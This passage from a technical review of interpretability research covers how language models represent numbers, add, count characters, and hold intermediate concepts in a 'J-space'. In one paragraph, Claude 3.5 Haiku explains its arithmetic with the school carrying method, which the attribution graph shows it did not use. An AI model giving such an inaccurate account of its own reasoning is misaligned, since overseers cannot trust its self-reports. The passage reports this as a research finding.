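Graphs built from a model's own neurons don't require training a transcoder and avoid its reconstruction error. As described earlier, researchers disagree about whether people can interpret those neurons. Arora and colleagues tested a separate question, whether circuits built from neurons need more parts than circuits built from sparse autoencoder features.

Their main test used Llama 3.1 8B and sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have" instead of "has". They used mean ablation and logit differences, as in the name-completion study, but here a faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model's score.

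Arora and colleagues made two choices that kept their neuron circuits small. They treated the hidden neurons of an MLP layer as the units, whereas earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the layer's output, and this made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. They also changed how each unit's effect is estimated. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages gradients over several steps between two activations. They instead used RelP, which freezes the nonlinear parts of the model and needs one backward pass instead of ten.

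With both changes, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. These circuits were as good as circuits of the same size built from sparse autoencoder features. The connections were less compact, and a circuit needed about 100,000 of the edges between the 1,000 most important neurons to keep more than 80% of the full score.

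Arora and colleagues also traced the Dallas question in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into the same six groups as Haiku's features, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The labels were approximate; one of the two "Dallas" neurons responded mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas.

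Changing the strength of each group altered the model's top answer as expected in five of the six cases. When the researchers suppressed the Texas neurons, Llama named the capital of another state. On most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state. These results support the two-step account in a second model, although suppressing Texas is a weaker test than replacing it with California and getting Sacramento.

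Ameisen and colleagues found that both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders clearly outperformed neurons. Their findings do not necessarily contradict the neuron results of Arora and colleagues, because the two studies selected neurons differently. Ameisen and colleagues kept neurons with high activations, which may have little to do with a particular answer, while Arora and colleagues kept those with the largest estimated effect on the answer. Arora and colleagues also compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, not cross-layer transcoders, so neither study compares the best version of each method on the same task.

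The two kinds of unit may also overlap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". It distinguishes how well a substitute reconstructs each layer's output from how well the whole substitute model reproduces the original's predictions. Improving one measure of a graph need not improve the others. In the joint review, further training reduced the divergence between a GPT-2 substitute's predictions and the original's from 0.33 to 0.20, but the share of influence that passed through features instead of error terms fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

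Neuron circuits have no reconstruction error, but they still don't explain where heads attend, because RelP also freezes attention patterns. Arora and colleagues add that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them.

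## How models add numbers and count characters

Arithmetic is useful for studying intermediate results because researchers know the correct value at every step and can run thousands of problems that differ by a single digit. In one very small model, they have described nearly all of the calculation.

### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to find the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model learned to place the numbers around circles and add them by adding angles.

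An ordinary clock works the same way with 12 numbers. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Adding five hours to nine o'clock gives 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2.

The model holds each angle as a cosine and a sine, and it gets the combined angle from their products:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

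For 9 and 5, the cosine is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°.

The model then scores every possible answer *c* by how close its angle is to the combined one:

score of *c* = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

where *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The correct answer scores 1, but on the clock its neighbours, 1 and 3, still score 0.87. The model gets a clearer winner by using five circles, on which adding 1 moves the point by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps of 1/113 of a turn. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5. An answer that is eight too high scores 0.998 on the first circle but only 1.4 in total, and one that is one too high scores −2.0.

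Nanda and colleagues found this procedure in the weights and activations. For example, one direction in the MLP layer was roughly 44.6 cos *x* cos *y* − 43.6 sin *x* sin *y*, which, apart from its scale, almost exactly matches the first identity. The five waves explained 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing any one of them raised the loss sharply, and removing everything else from the logits lowered it by 70%.

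This model also shows what happens during grokking, the late jump in accuracy described earlier. The model memorised its training sums during the first 1,400 passes through the data, then gradually built the circular mechanism over the next 8,000, while still performing poorly on new sums. Its accuracy on new sums jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

Other small networks trained on the same task can learn qualitatively different mechanisms when the training settings change, according to work cited in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). The choice of analysis also affects what researchers find. Earlier studies of modular multiplication found a dense mixture of frequencies and no clear procedure. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), those studies used the wrong frequencies for that task, and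 the network turns multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5.

### A helix for ordinary numbers

Language models learn about numbers from ordinary text, where sums don't wrap around at 113. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for circles in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Number representations in GPT-J repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and also changed steadily as the numbers grew. The researchers modelled the stream at a number *a* as

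*h*(*a*) = *C* × [*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where the matrix *C* maps these nine values into the residual stream. A line combined with one circle traces a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so they call this version with four circles a generalised helix. The table shows how 36 + 59 would work on it.

| Part of the helix | 36 | 59 | Sum | What the sum means |
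|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| Circle of 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| Circle of 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| Circle of 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | last two digits are 95 |
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 | 95 |

The parts complement one another. On the circle of 100, one unit is only 3.6°, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94. On the circle of 10, one unit is 36°, which makes neighboring numbers easier to tell apart, but 85 and 95 share the same point.

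To test whether models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the first number of a sum with a version of its clean-prompt activation rebuilt from the nine values. At the best layer in GPT-J, this raised the logit of the clean prompt's answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. Keeping only the nine directions along which the activations varied most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. These results are strong evidence that GPT-J uses the circles when it adds.

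GPT-J adds two numbers in stages across its 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after the small model's method.

The account is weakest at the middle stage, where the researchers suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities but couldn't isolate them doing so. The helix for the sum also had less causal effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, perhaps because Llama has gated neurons. For problems such as *a* × 1.5, the helix did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation (5.16 against 6.65), so number representations must contain some structure that the helix doesn't capture.

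### Many neurons with narrow rules

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had started from individual neurons and reached a different description in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied all four basic operations in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. When Llama 3 8B answers "226 − 68 =", one active neuron fires for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or a property of one input, such as an even first number. The model answers 158 because that number satisfies many of these rules at once and gets a small boost from each, though no single neuron identifies it. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

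In Llama 3 8B, 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers, about 1.5% of the total, were enough to keep most of the model's performance. An automatic test matched 91% of these neurons to at least one rule. When the researchers disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, while accuracy on other problems fell less. The researchers could also identify the neurons that mattered for a given problem from its numbers and answer alone.

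Researchers chose the categories of rule after looking at plots of neuron activity, so the 91% figure depends on their choice. The knockout experiments are better evidence, because the wrong categories would not have predicted which problems the model would do worse on.

The rules also help explain mistakes, though not as the researchers first expected. Problems that Llama got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than those it got right, but these neurons gave the correct answer less total support. In Pythia, the rules built up gradually during training, and the researchers found no sign that they replaced an earlier mechanism, as happened with the memorised answers in the modular addition model.

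### Two paths to 95 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The attribution graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows the model working out the rough size of the sum and its last digit in parallel. The main steps, as Lindsey and colleagues describe them, are these:

| Step | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inputs | about 36, about 59 | ends in 6, ends in 9 |
| Look up the combination | near 36 plus near 60 | 6 plus 9 |
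| Partial result | sum is near 92 | sum ends in 5 |

If "near 92" covered 88 to 97, 95 would be the only number in the range that ends in 5. The real features have less sharp edges, and the graph also includes a path of intermediate precision. Haiku doesn't need to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, because the rough path works with each number's overall size instead of its tens digit.

When asked how it got the answer, Haiku describes adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for the answer in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as before, so the explanation describes the method taught in school rather than the one the model used.

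The look-up step in the middle has a mathematical reason. Suppose that a feature adds up one contribution from each input and fires when the total passes a threshold. Then

input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature fires for both sums on the left, it must also fire for at least one on the right, where the totals are 4 and 6. It therefore cannot detect "the sum is 5" in one step. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that something must first recognise particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9.

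The argument covers ordinary neurons and transcoder features, but not every gated neuron. For example, a gated neuron that multiplies *a* + *b* − 4 by 6 − *a* − *b* gives a positive result only when the whole numbers *a* and *b* add up to 5. In a gated model, a transcoder might therefore show a look-up step that the original neurons don't need.

Interventions in Haiku itself support the claim that it uses two paths. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the features for "ends in 5" weakened, but the rough-size path stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. The match with 9 + 9 may be a coincidence, since suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91 rather than 92, which would have matched 6 + 6. Suppressing the rough-size features at the input did not affect the last-digit path.

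The feature for 6 plus 9 also appears in text that contains no written sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps Haiku predict the year of publication. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 is from 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate result. On the prompt "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 plus 5 promote 9 as the answer, but features that detect a longer expression help the model use the 9 in a multiplication, and it answers 27.

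### One mechanism or several

The helix describes what the residual stream contains, and the narrow rules describe when neurons fire. Both can be true of the same model, because a neuron that applies a threshold to a wave behaves like a rule. Take a neuron that reads the sum *s* from the circle of 10:

input = cos(2π(*s* − 5)/10)

With a threshold of 0.9, the neuron fires only when the sum ends in 5. A neuron that reads the circle of 100 and peaks at 95 can fire for sums from 90 to 100, so it detects the sum's approximate size. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 were the most common in GPT-J's important neurons. Replacing those neurons' inputs with fitted waves preserved about 75% of the performance that the real inputs gave.

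Haiku's two paths fit the same account, with the faster circles supplying the last digit and the slow circle and the line supplying the size. Ameisen and colleagues describe their features as high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method. They also found some features that circles can't easily express, such as one for numbers that start with 9. Nikankin and colleagues likewise consider the circles one part of a more complex mechanism.

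Researchers still disagree about how a model gets from two numbers to their sum. In the Clock account, the model multiplies cosines and sines, which would work for any pair of numbers. In the narrow-rule account, it has learned many separate patterns, which may support some combinations less well than others. No study has observed the multiplication inside a pretrained model, so there is stronger evidence that models store numbers on circles than that they add them by a general method. Part of the disagreement also comes from studying different tasks and models. Nikankin and colleagues focused on Llama and all four operations, while Kantamneni and Tegmark focused on addition in GPT-J, where the helix fits best.

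Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is four months after June?" partly by adding 6 and 4 on circles with base-10 periods, according to a study by Feucht and colleagues. The model often fails when the sum goes past 12. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) built on that study and tried to correct these failures by training the model to place the two input numbers more exactly on their circles, without training it on the answers. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% they got from ordinary training on answers.

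The researchers then patched the tidier circles from the trained model into the original, which raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Patching the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the gain from training. The circles are therefore a useful training target, but the improvement depended on changes elsewhere in the activations, even though the circles became sharper as the answers improved.

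### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

Models often solve a problem in one form and fail it in another. Llama 3 8B, for example, gets 75% of a set of multiplications right when they are written as bare symbols, 97% when they are written as Python code and 65% when they are written as word problems. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, July 2026) tested whether three Llama 3 models use the same neurons for all three forms.

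For each form, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer, then selected those that ranked highly in all three. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. Disabling the shared neurons quickly impaired arithmetic, whereas disabling the same number of random ones had little effect. Most of the performance remained when they kept only the shared neurons in those MLP layers and left attention and the earlier layers unchanged.

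Naganna and colleagues also looked for problems that the model solved in one form and failed in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of a different one.

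The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. The copied activations come from layers 16 and up, and a probe can read the answer from layer 19. By then, the successful run has mostly computed the result, so the patch may only transfer a finished answer. The test does show that the same neurons can write the answer in either form. But the original failure could have begun earlier, for instance when the model extracted the numbers from a word problem.

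On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same set of rule types in all three forms, though the sets usually overlapped. The share was highest for addition, at 53.9%.

### Counting characters on a curve

Old emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to count the characters in the line so far, infer the width from earlier lines and determine whether the next word will fit. It receives tokens of varying length and no image of the page, so it has to compute the count itself. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

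Researchers averaged the residual stream at each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Ten features cover the curve in overlapping stretches. For example, one fires at about 35 to 55 characters and the next at about 45 to 65. The features and the curve are two descriptions of the same representation.

A probe along a single direction could also predict the count, with an *R*² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), but that fit alone doesn't show that Haiku stores the count as a position on a straight line. To test the curve, Gurnee and colleagues took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and swapped in the average for another count, changing only the six dimensions that contain the curve. This changed whether the model broke the line. Removing those dimensions harmed the prediction of line breaks much more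 than the prediction of other tokens.

Several attention heads in the first layer form a rough count of the characters since the last line break. They estimate how many tokens have passed, multiply by about four characters per token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, and the curve that represents the count appears only when the outputs are added together. Five heads in this layer predict the count with an *R*² of 0.93, and heads in the next layer raise it to 0.97.

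### Why a curve is more useful than a line

Haiku must then compare the count with the line width, which it stores on a similar curve at the previous line break. An attention head compares the two by taking a dot product. This would fail if both numbers lay on a straight line, because the score would be their product and would keep rising after the line of text was full. For a width of 50, a count of 45 would score 2,250 and a count of 60 would score 3,000.

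On a circle, the head can rotate one position before comparing it with the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each character takes up 2° and the head turns the count forward by 10°. The score is then

score = cos(2° × (width − count) − 10°)

It reaches its maximum of 1 when five characters remain, whatever the width. It is 0.87 when 20 remain and 0 when 50 remain. The small model of modular addition scores its possible answers in the same way. Haiku's curve twists through more dimensions than a circle, which lets it separate nearby counts more sharply.

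Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads, which they called boundary heads, whose query and key matrices line up each character count with a slightly larger line width. A boundary head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. The output of a single head is ambiguous. For example, the first one they describe gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining. Haiku adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets, which together distinguish the number of characters remaining across the whole range.

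The last comparison is simpler because finding which of two numbers is larger takes only a weighted sum and a threshold, while finding where they match takes a curve. Near its end, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions. The word fits if the first number is at least as large as the second, and a single flat boundary separates the cases where it fits from those where it doesn't. When tokens in real text were ranked using this boundary, a randomly chosen line break ranked above a randomly chosen other token 91% of the time.

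Earlier sections mostly treated a feature as one direction, where a larger value means more of a concept such as France or Texas. A count needs a different representation, because 120 characters isn't a stronger version of 40. If counts lie along a curve, the model can represent 150 values at similar strength, keep neighbouring values similar and compare them by rotation. Researchers testing this representation have to move a point along the curve, since scaling one direction could produce a state that matches no count. They also have to know which quantity to look for. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress with probes and patching until they used an attribution graph to find the right features. They caution that describing the geometry takes a lot of work and suits known quantities, such as counts, better than concepts that are hard to put on a scale.

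Other models count in a similar way, though not always as well. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that size alone doesn't determine how well open models predict line breaks. Todd and colleagues found a helix-like curve in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing its three main dimensions made the model's line-break predictions much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions did not. Training the model to follow an ideal helix reduced its average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3. But patching the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so here too most of the benefit came from changes outside the helix.

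## A shared format for intermediate results: the J-space findings

Each intermediate result in the earlier sections, such as the Texas step in producing Austin or the character count used to place a line break, had to be found with its own features or probes. If a model kept many such results in a common format, one tool could read them all, and later layers could use a result without a separate mechanism for each source. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) reports evidence for such a format in Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers found it by looking for activations that make a model more likely to say particular words.

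### Reading an activation by the words it leads to

If the residual stream at one position and layer shifted slightly, the final layer's stream would shift too, both there and at later positions. A matrix called the Jacobian records the size of each of these effects. To build the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

*Jₗ* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer *l*, position *t*), over prompts and all *t*′ ≥ *t*

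To read an activation, they multiply it by the averaged matrix and then apply the model's own unembedding:

J-lens scores at layer *l* = LayerNorm(*Jₗhₗ*) · *U*

Leaving out *Jₗ* gives the logit lens. The few tokens with the highest scores serve as a description of the activation.

The averaging matters because an activation has different effects in different contexts. An activation that represents a spider might push the model towards "8" in a question about legs and towards "web" in a story. In both contexts, it should also make the word "spider" more likely, now or later in the text.

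Gurnee and colleagues number layers by depth, from 0 to 100. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readouts are mostly noise before about layer 38, and after about layer 92 they turn into predictions of the next token. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate results, the J-lens found those results more reliably than the logit lens or the tuned lens. Even a J-lens averaged over 10 prompts did better than the other two.

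In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's invitation, Neel Nanda (2026) explains why the J-lens and the tuned lens differ. The tuned lens is trained to learn what usually follows from an activation, so it can show the answer before the model has looked it up. The J-lens uses a Jacobian, which measures the effect of a change to the activation too small to trigger that look-up. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) limit this argument by proving that if activations were Gaussian, the average Jacobian would exactly equal the slope of the best linear prediction of the final states. The J-lens's advantage must then come from activations not being Gaussian, or from other differences, such as the tuned lens's focus on the next token.

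### Swapping two concepts

The J-lens gives each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. To replace one concept with another, Gurnee and colleagues put the two vectors side by side in a matrix *V* and calculate how much of each the stream contains:

(*c₁*, *c₂*) = *V*⁺*h*

Here *V*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *V*, which allows for the two vectors not being at right angles. The researchers then exchange the two amounts:

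*h*′ = *h* + *V*[(*c₂*, *c₁*) − (*c₁*, *c₂*)]

If the stream held 6 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap would remove 5 units of "spider" and add 5 of "ant". It leaves anything at right angles to both vectors unchanged. It has the same purpose as the country swap described earlier but needs no labelled examples.

### What counts as J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so J-lens vectors in large enough numbers could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce when added in positive amounts:

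*a₁v₁* + *a₂v₂* + … + *aₖvₖ*, with every *a* ≥ 0 and *k* ≤ 25

*J-Space* (2026) explains that the J-space, despite its name, is a union of many low-dimensional cones and not a vector space. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in this set, and the rest of the activation lies outside the J-space.

The limit of 25 comes from measurements in the middle layers. After about 25 J-lens vectors, adding another improved the match to the activations no more than adding a random direction did. Beyond what random directions explain, these vectors account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, so most of the stream's content is outside the J-space.

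### Changing the middle step

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal without naming it. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" with "ant" at every position, the answer changed from "8" to "6".

Swaps also worked on intermediate results that were not facts about the world. In one prompt, the model had last chosen A, was told whether the outcome had made it happy or sad, and had to choose again between A and B. At the final full stop, the J-lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Exchanging them reversed the model's choice in both versions. When the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the J-lens showed the English word "big", and replacing it with "long" made the model answer "long" in Chinese. Swapping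 a planned rhyme changed both the rhyme and the word before it, much as it had in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested swaps on 50 two-step factual prompts, replacing the true middle step with a randomly chosen item from the same category. The answer that follows from the replacement became the model's top answer in 54% of trials in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded less often in all three models.

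Swapping "spider" for "ant" could also succeed just because the "spider" vector overlaps with the one for "8" and the "ant" vector with the one for "6", so that the swap removes some "8" and adds some "6". In that case, it should start to work at the same depth as swapping "8" for "6" directly. In Sonnet 4.5, however, swaps of the middle step took effect about 17 percent earlier than swaps of the answer.

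Nanda considers a related possibility, a version of the additive route to "euro". The model might reach "Paris" by adding a general "French" feature to a request for a capital, without a separate step for France. If so, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well in the same layers. But in the layers between the two steps, swapping the middle concept affected Claude's output much more than swapping the answer did.

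### The small part that carries the effect

These swaps use directions that the J-lens picked out, so they don't show whether the rest of the activation could have the same effect. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation of each middle concept without using the J-lens. They averaged activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways and contained different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split the result into a J-space component, which typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. The table shows how often each swap changed the answer to the one the new concept implied, across 90 two-step prompts.

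| What the researchers swapped | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

In the last row, the researchers kept the J-space values for the original concept as they were in the normal run. The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. But holding those values fixed also keeps the original concept in the J-space. If the J-space still represents China while the remainder represents France, an answer about China shows that the model follows the J-space when the two conflict. The remainder might have a larger effect of its own if the J-space represented neither country.

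### 21, then 42, then 49

For a longer chain, Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". At the last position, 21 ranked first in the J-lens readout at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Because layers run in sequence, the results would have to appear in this order if each step used the previous one.

The researchers checked these depths without the lens. They took the average difference between activations from prompts where the first sum was 21 and prompts where it was another number, then added it to the residual stream one layer at a time. This changed the answer at around layer 71 but had no effect in earlier or later layers. The same test had an effect at around layer 79 for the second result and only in the last few layers for the third.

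Swaps in Sonnet 4.5 showed that later steps operate on these values. Replacing 21 with 63 made the model favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7, while replacing 42 with 63 made it favour 70, which is 63 + 7. The same number had a different effect in each place, which suggests that the swap did not merely push the model towards a particular output. The J-lens also showed "doubled", and swapping that for "tripled" made the model favour 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

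In the first addition, swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect on the answer, so the model seems to add them outside the J-space and write only their sum into it. In an attribution graph that Gurnee and colleagues built from J-lens vectors, most of the influence on the output passed through parts outside the J-space. The J-lens can therefore show a sequence of results while missing much of the computation that produces them.

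Models can also do this kind of calculation during an unrelated task. When Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 without writing it out while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the J-lens in the middle of the word "crookedly". When a model also had to keep another concept in mind, such as citrus fruits, that concept and the calculated answer rarely appeared at the same token.

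### One concept, many operations

If intermediate results share a common format, any operation that takes a country should be able to use the same France vector. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by replacing the France vector with the China vector as the model processed prompts that asked for a capital, a language and a continent. The answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia.

The researchers repeated the test with four countries, four months, four animals and four number words, using four questions for each category. Of the 192 swaps, 76 made the new concept's answer the model's top prediction. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 number swaps did. Of the 96 month and animal swaps, 34 succeeded. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens beforehand.

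The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them inside it in directions that don't match the vectors for number words. The swaps of 21 and 42 worked, so numbers can enter the J-space in at least some tasks. Still, the evidence for reuse across many operations is strong only for countries.

The model's weights offer some further evidence of a shared format. In the middle layers, the next MLP layer amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but it amplifies the directions that individual neurons write to no more than random ones. A small group of attention heads is especially good at copying J-lens vectors between positions. When Gurnee and colleagues injected a concept into the model's activations and asked the model what it detected, it named the concept 54% of the time. Silencing those heads lowered the rate to 9%, while silencing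 random heads did not lower it. Nanda finds the paper's claims about structure plausible but isn't convinced of all the details, and suspects some may not hold in other models.

Gurnee and colleagues compare this sharing with global workspace theory, an account of how information becomes consciously accessible in the human brain, but take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

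### Tasks that bypass the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping a concept in the J-space affects every task that depends on that concept, as it would if the J-space held everything a model uses. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage without naming the language and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question.

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
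| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language, after a French sentence is inserted | Yes | Yes |

Eight passages gave similar results. The language's name appeared in the J-lens about equally often whether or not the swap affected the task. A word's appearance in the J-lens therefore shows that it can be decoded, but an intervention is needed to show that the model uses it for a particular task.

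The swap covered only the question, so the model could still have taken the language from the passage when it continued the text. A second experiment made its swap at every position and used passages with lines of a fixed width. When Sonnet 4.5 continued such a passage, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When asked for the character count, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions. When asked for the first letter of that count, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions. Swapping every number in the forties for the matching one in the sixties changed these answers to "65" and "S" but did not move the line breaks.

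The swap did not move the line breaks, but this adds little because the J-space held no numbers to swap during line breaking. The model could break lines correctly while no count was readable in the J-space, which is better evidence that it doesn't need the J-space for this task. Haiku's curved representation of the count, described in the previous section, shows how a model could track the count without it.

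A model's representation of a concept can matter for one question and not for another. In one test, each of 63 items implied a concept without naming it. For example, one sentence implied France by describing a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. Removing the implied concept's J-lens vector between layers 38 and 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name the concept. But when the model had to name something else of the same kind, such as another country, the removal made it wrongly give the implied concept about five times as often. The early representation apparently helps the model avoid answering "France" when asked for a different country.

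### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the J-space's contents more broadly. At each position, across a range of layers, they removed the part of the stream along each of the ten most active J-lens vectors. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens so that the ablation would not simply block the answer. Widening the range of layers made the ablation stronger.

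The heaviest ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions from near-perfect to almost zero, while changing far fewer predictions on ordinary text. In tests on fourteen tasks, even heavy ablation barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions from MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), sentiment classification, grammar judgements or finding answers in a given text. But it lowered scores on translation, summarisation, analogies, sonnet writing, decoding a simple cipher and open trivia questions to well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

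The model depended less on the J-space when it wrote out its reasoning. Ablating the J-space hurt performance on school-level maths problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues explain that once the model has written down a result, it no longer has to keep it in the J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that survived ablation as more automatic, but the pattern also partly follows the form of the answer. MMLU and trivia questions both test knowledge, yet ablation harmed performance only on the trivia questions, where the model has to produce an answer instead of choosing one. They suggest that independence from the J-space could itself define what is automatic for a model. That definition would make the term consistent, but calling a task automatic would then no longer explain why it survives. They acknowledge that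 they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

### What the lens misses

A concept whose name takes several tokens has no J-lens vector of its own. Photosynthesis, for example, shows up only as the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues partly solved this with the template lens, which builds a direction for a whole word from activations at the end of short passages that lead up to it. In a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, they used it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, which changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first token of each name did not work. As intermediate concepts grew from one token to four, the J-lens became much worse at reading and swapping them, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. But the template lens needs its list of words in advance, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows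 the final answer instead of the intermediate concept.

The J-lens also gives no relations between the concepts it finds. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show which belongs to which.

The lack of clear lens readings in the first third of the layers is harder to interpret. Yan and colleagues found that treating the rest of Qwen3-8B as a linear map caused the largest errors in early layers, where the most computation remains, so the lens could be missing results that are already there. In the open models described earlier, Patchscopes could on average decode the bridge entity at about these depths.

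One of Gurnee and colleagues' tests suggests that the model's processing does change at about layer 38. They replaced a country's input vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the mixture, but from around layer 38 it was close to one country or the other. They measured this without the J-lens, so the boundary is probably not just a product of that method. It may mark where the model settles on one reading of a word, and earlier layers could still hold intermediate results.

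### Results on open models

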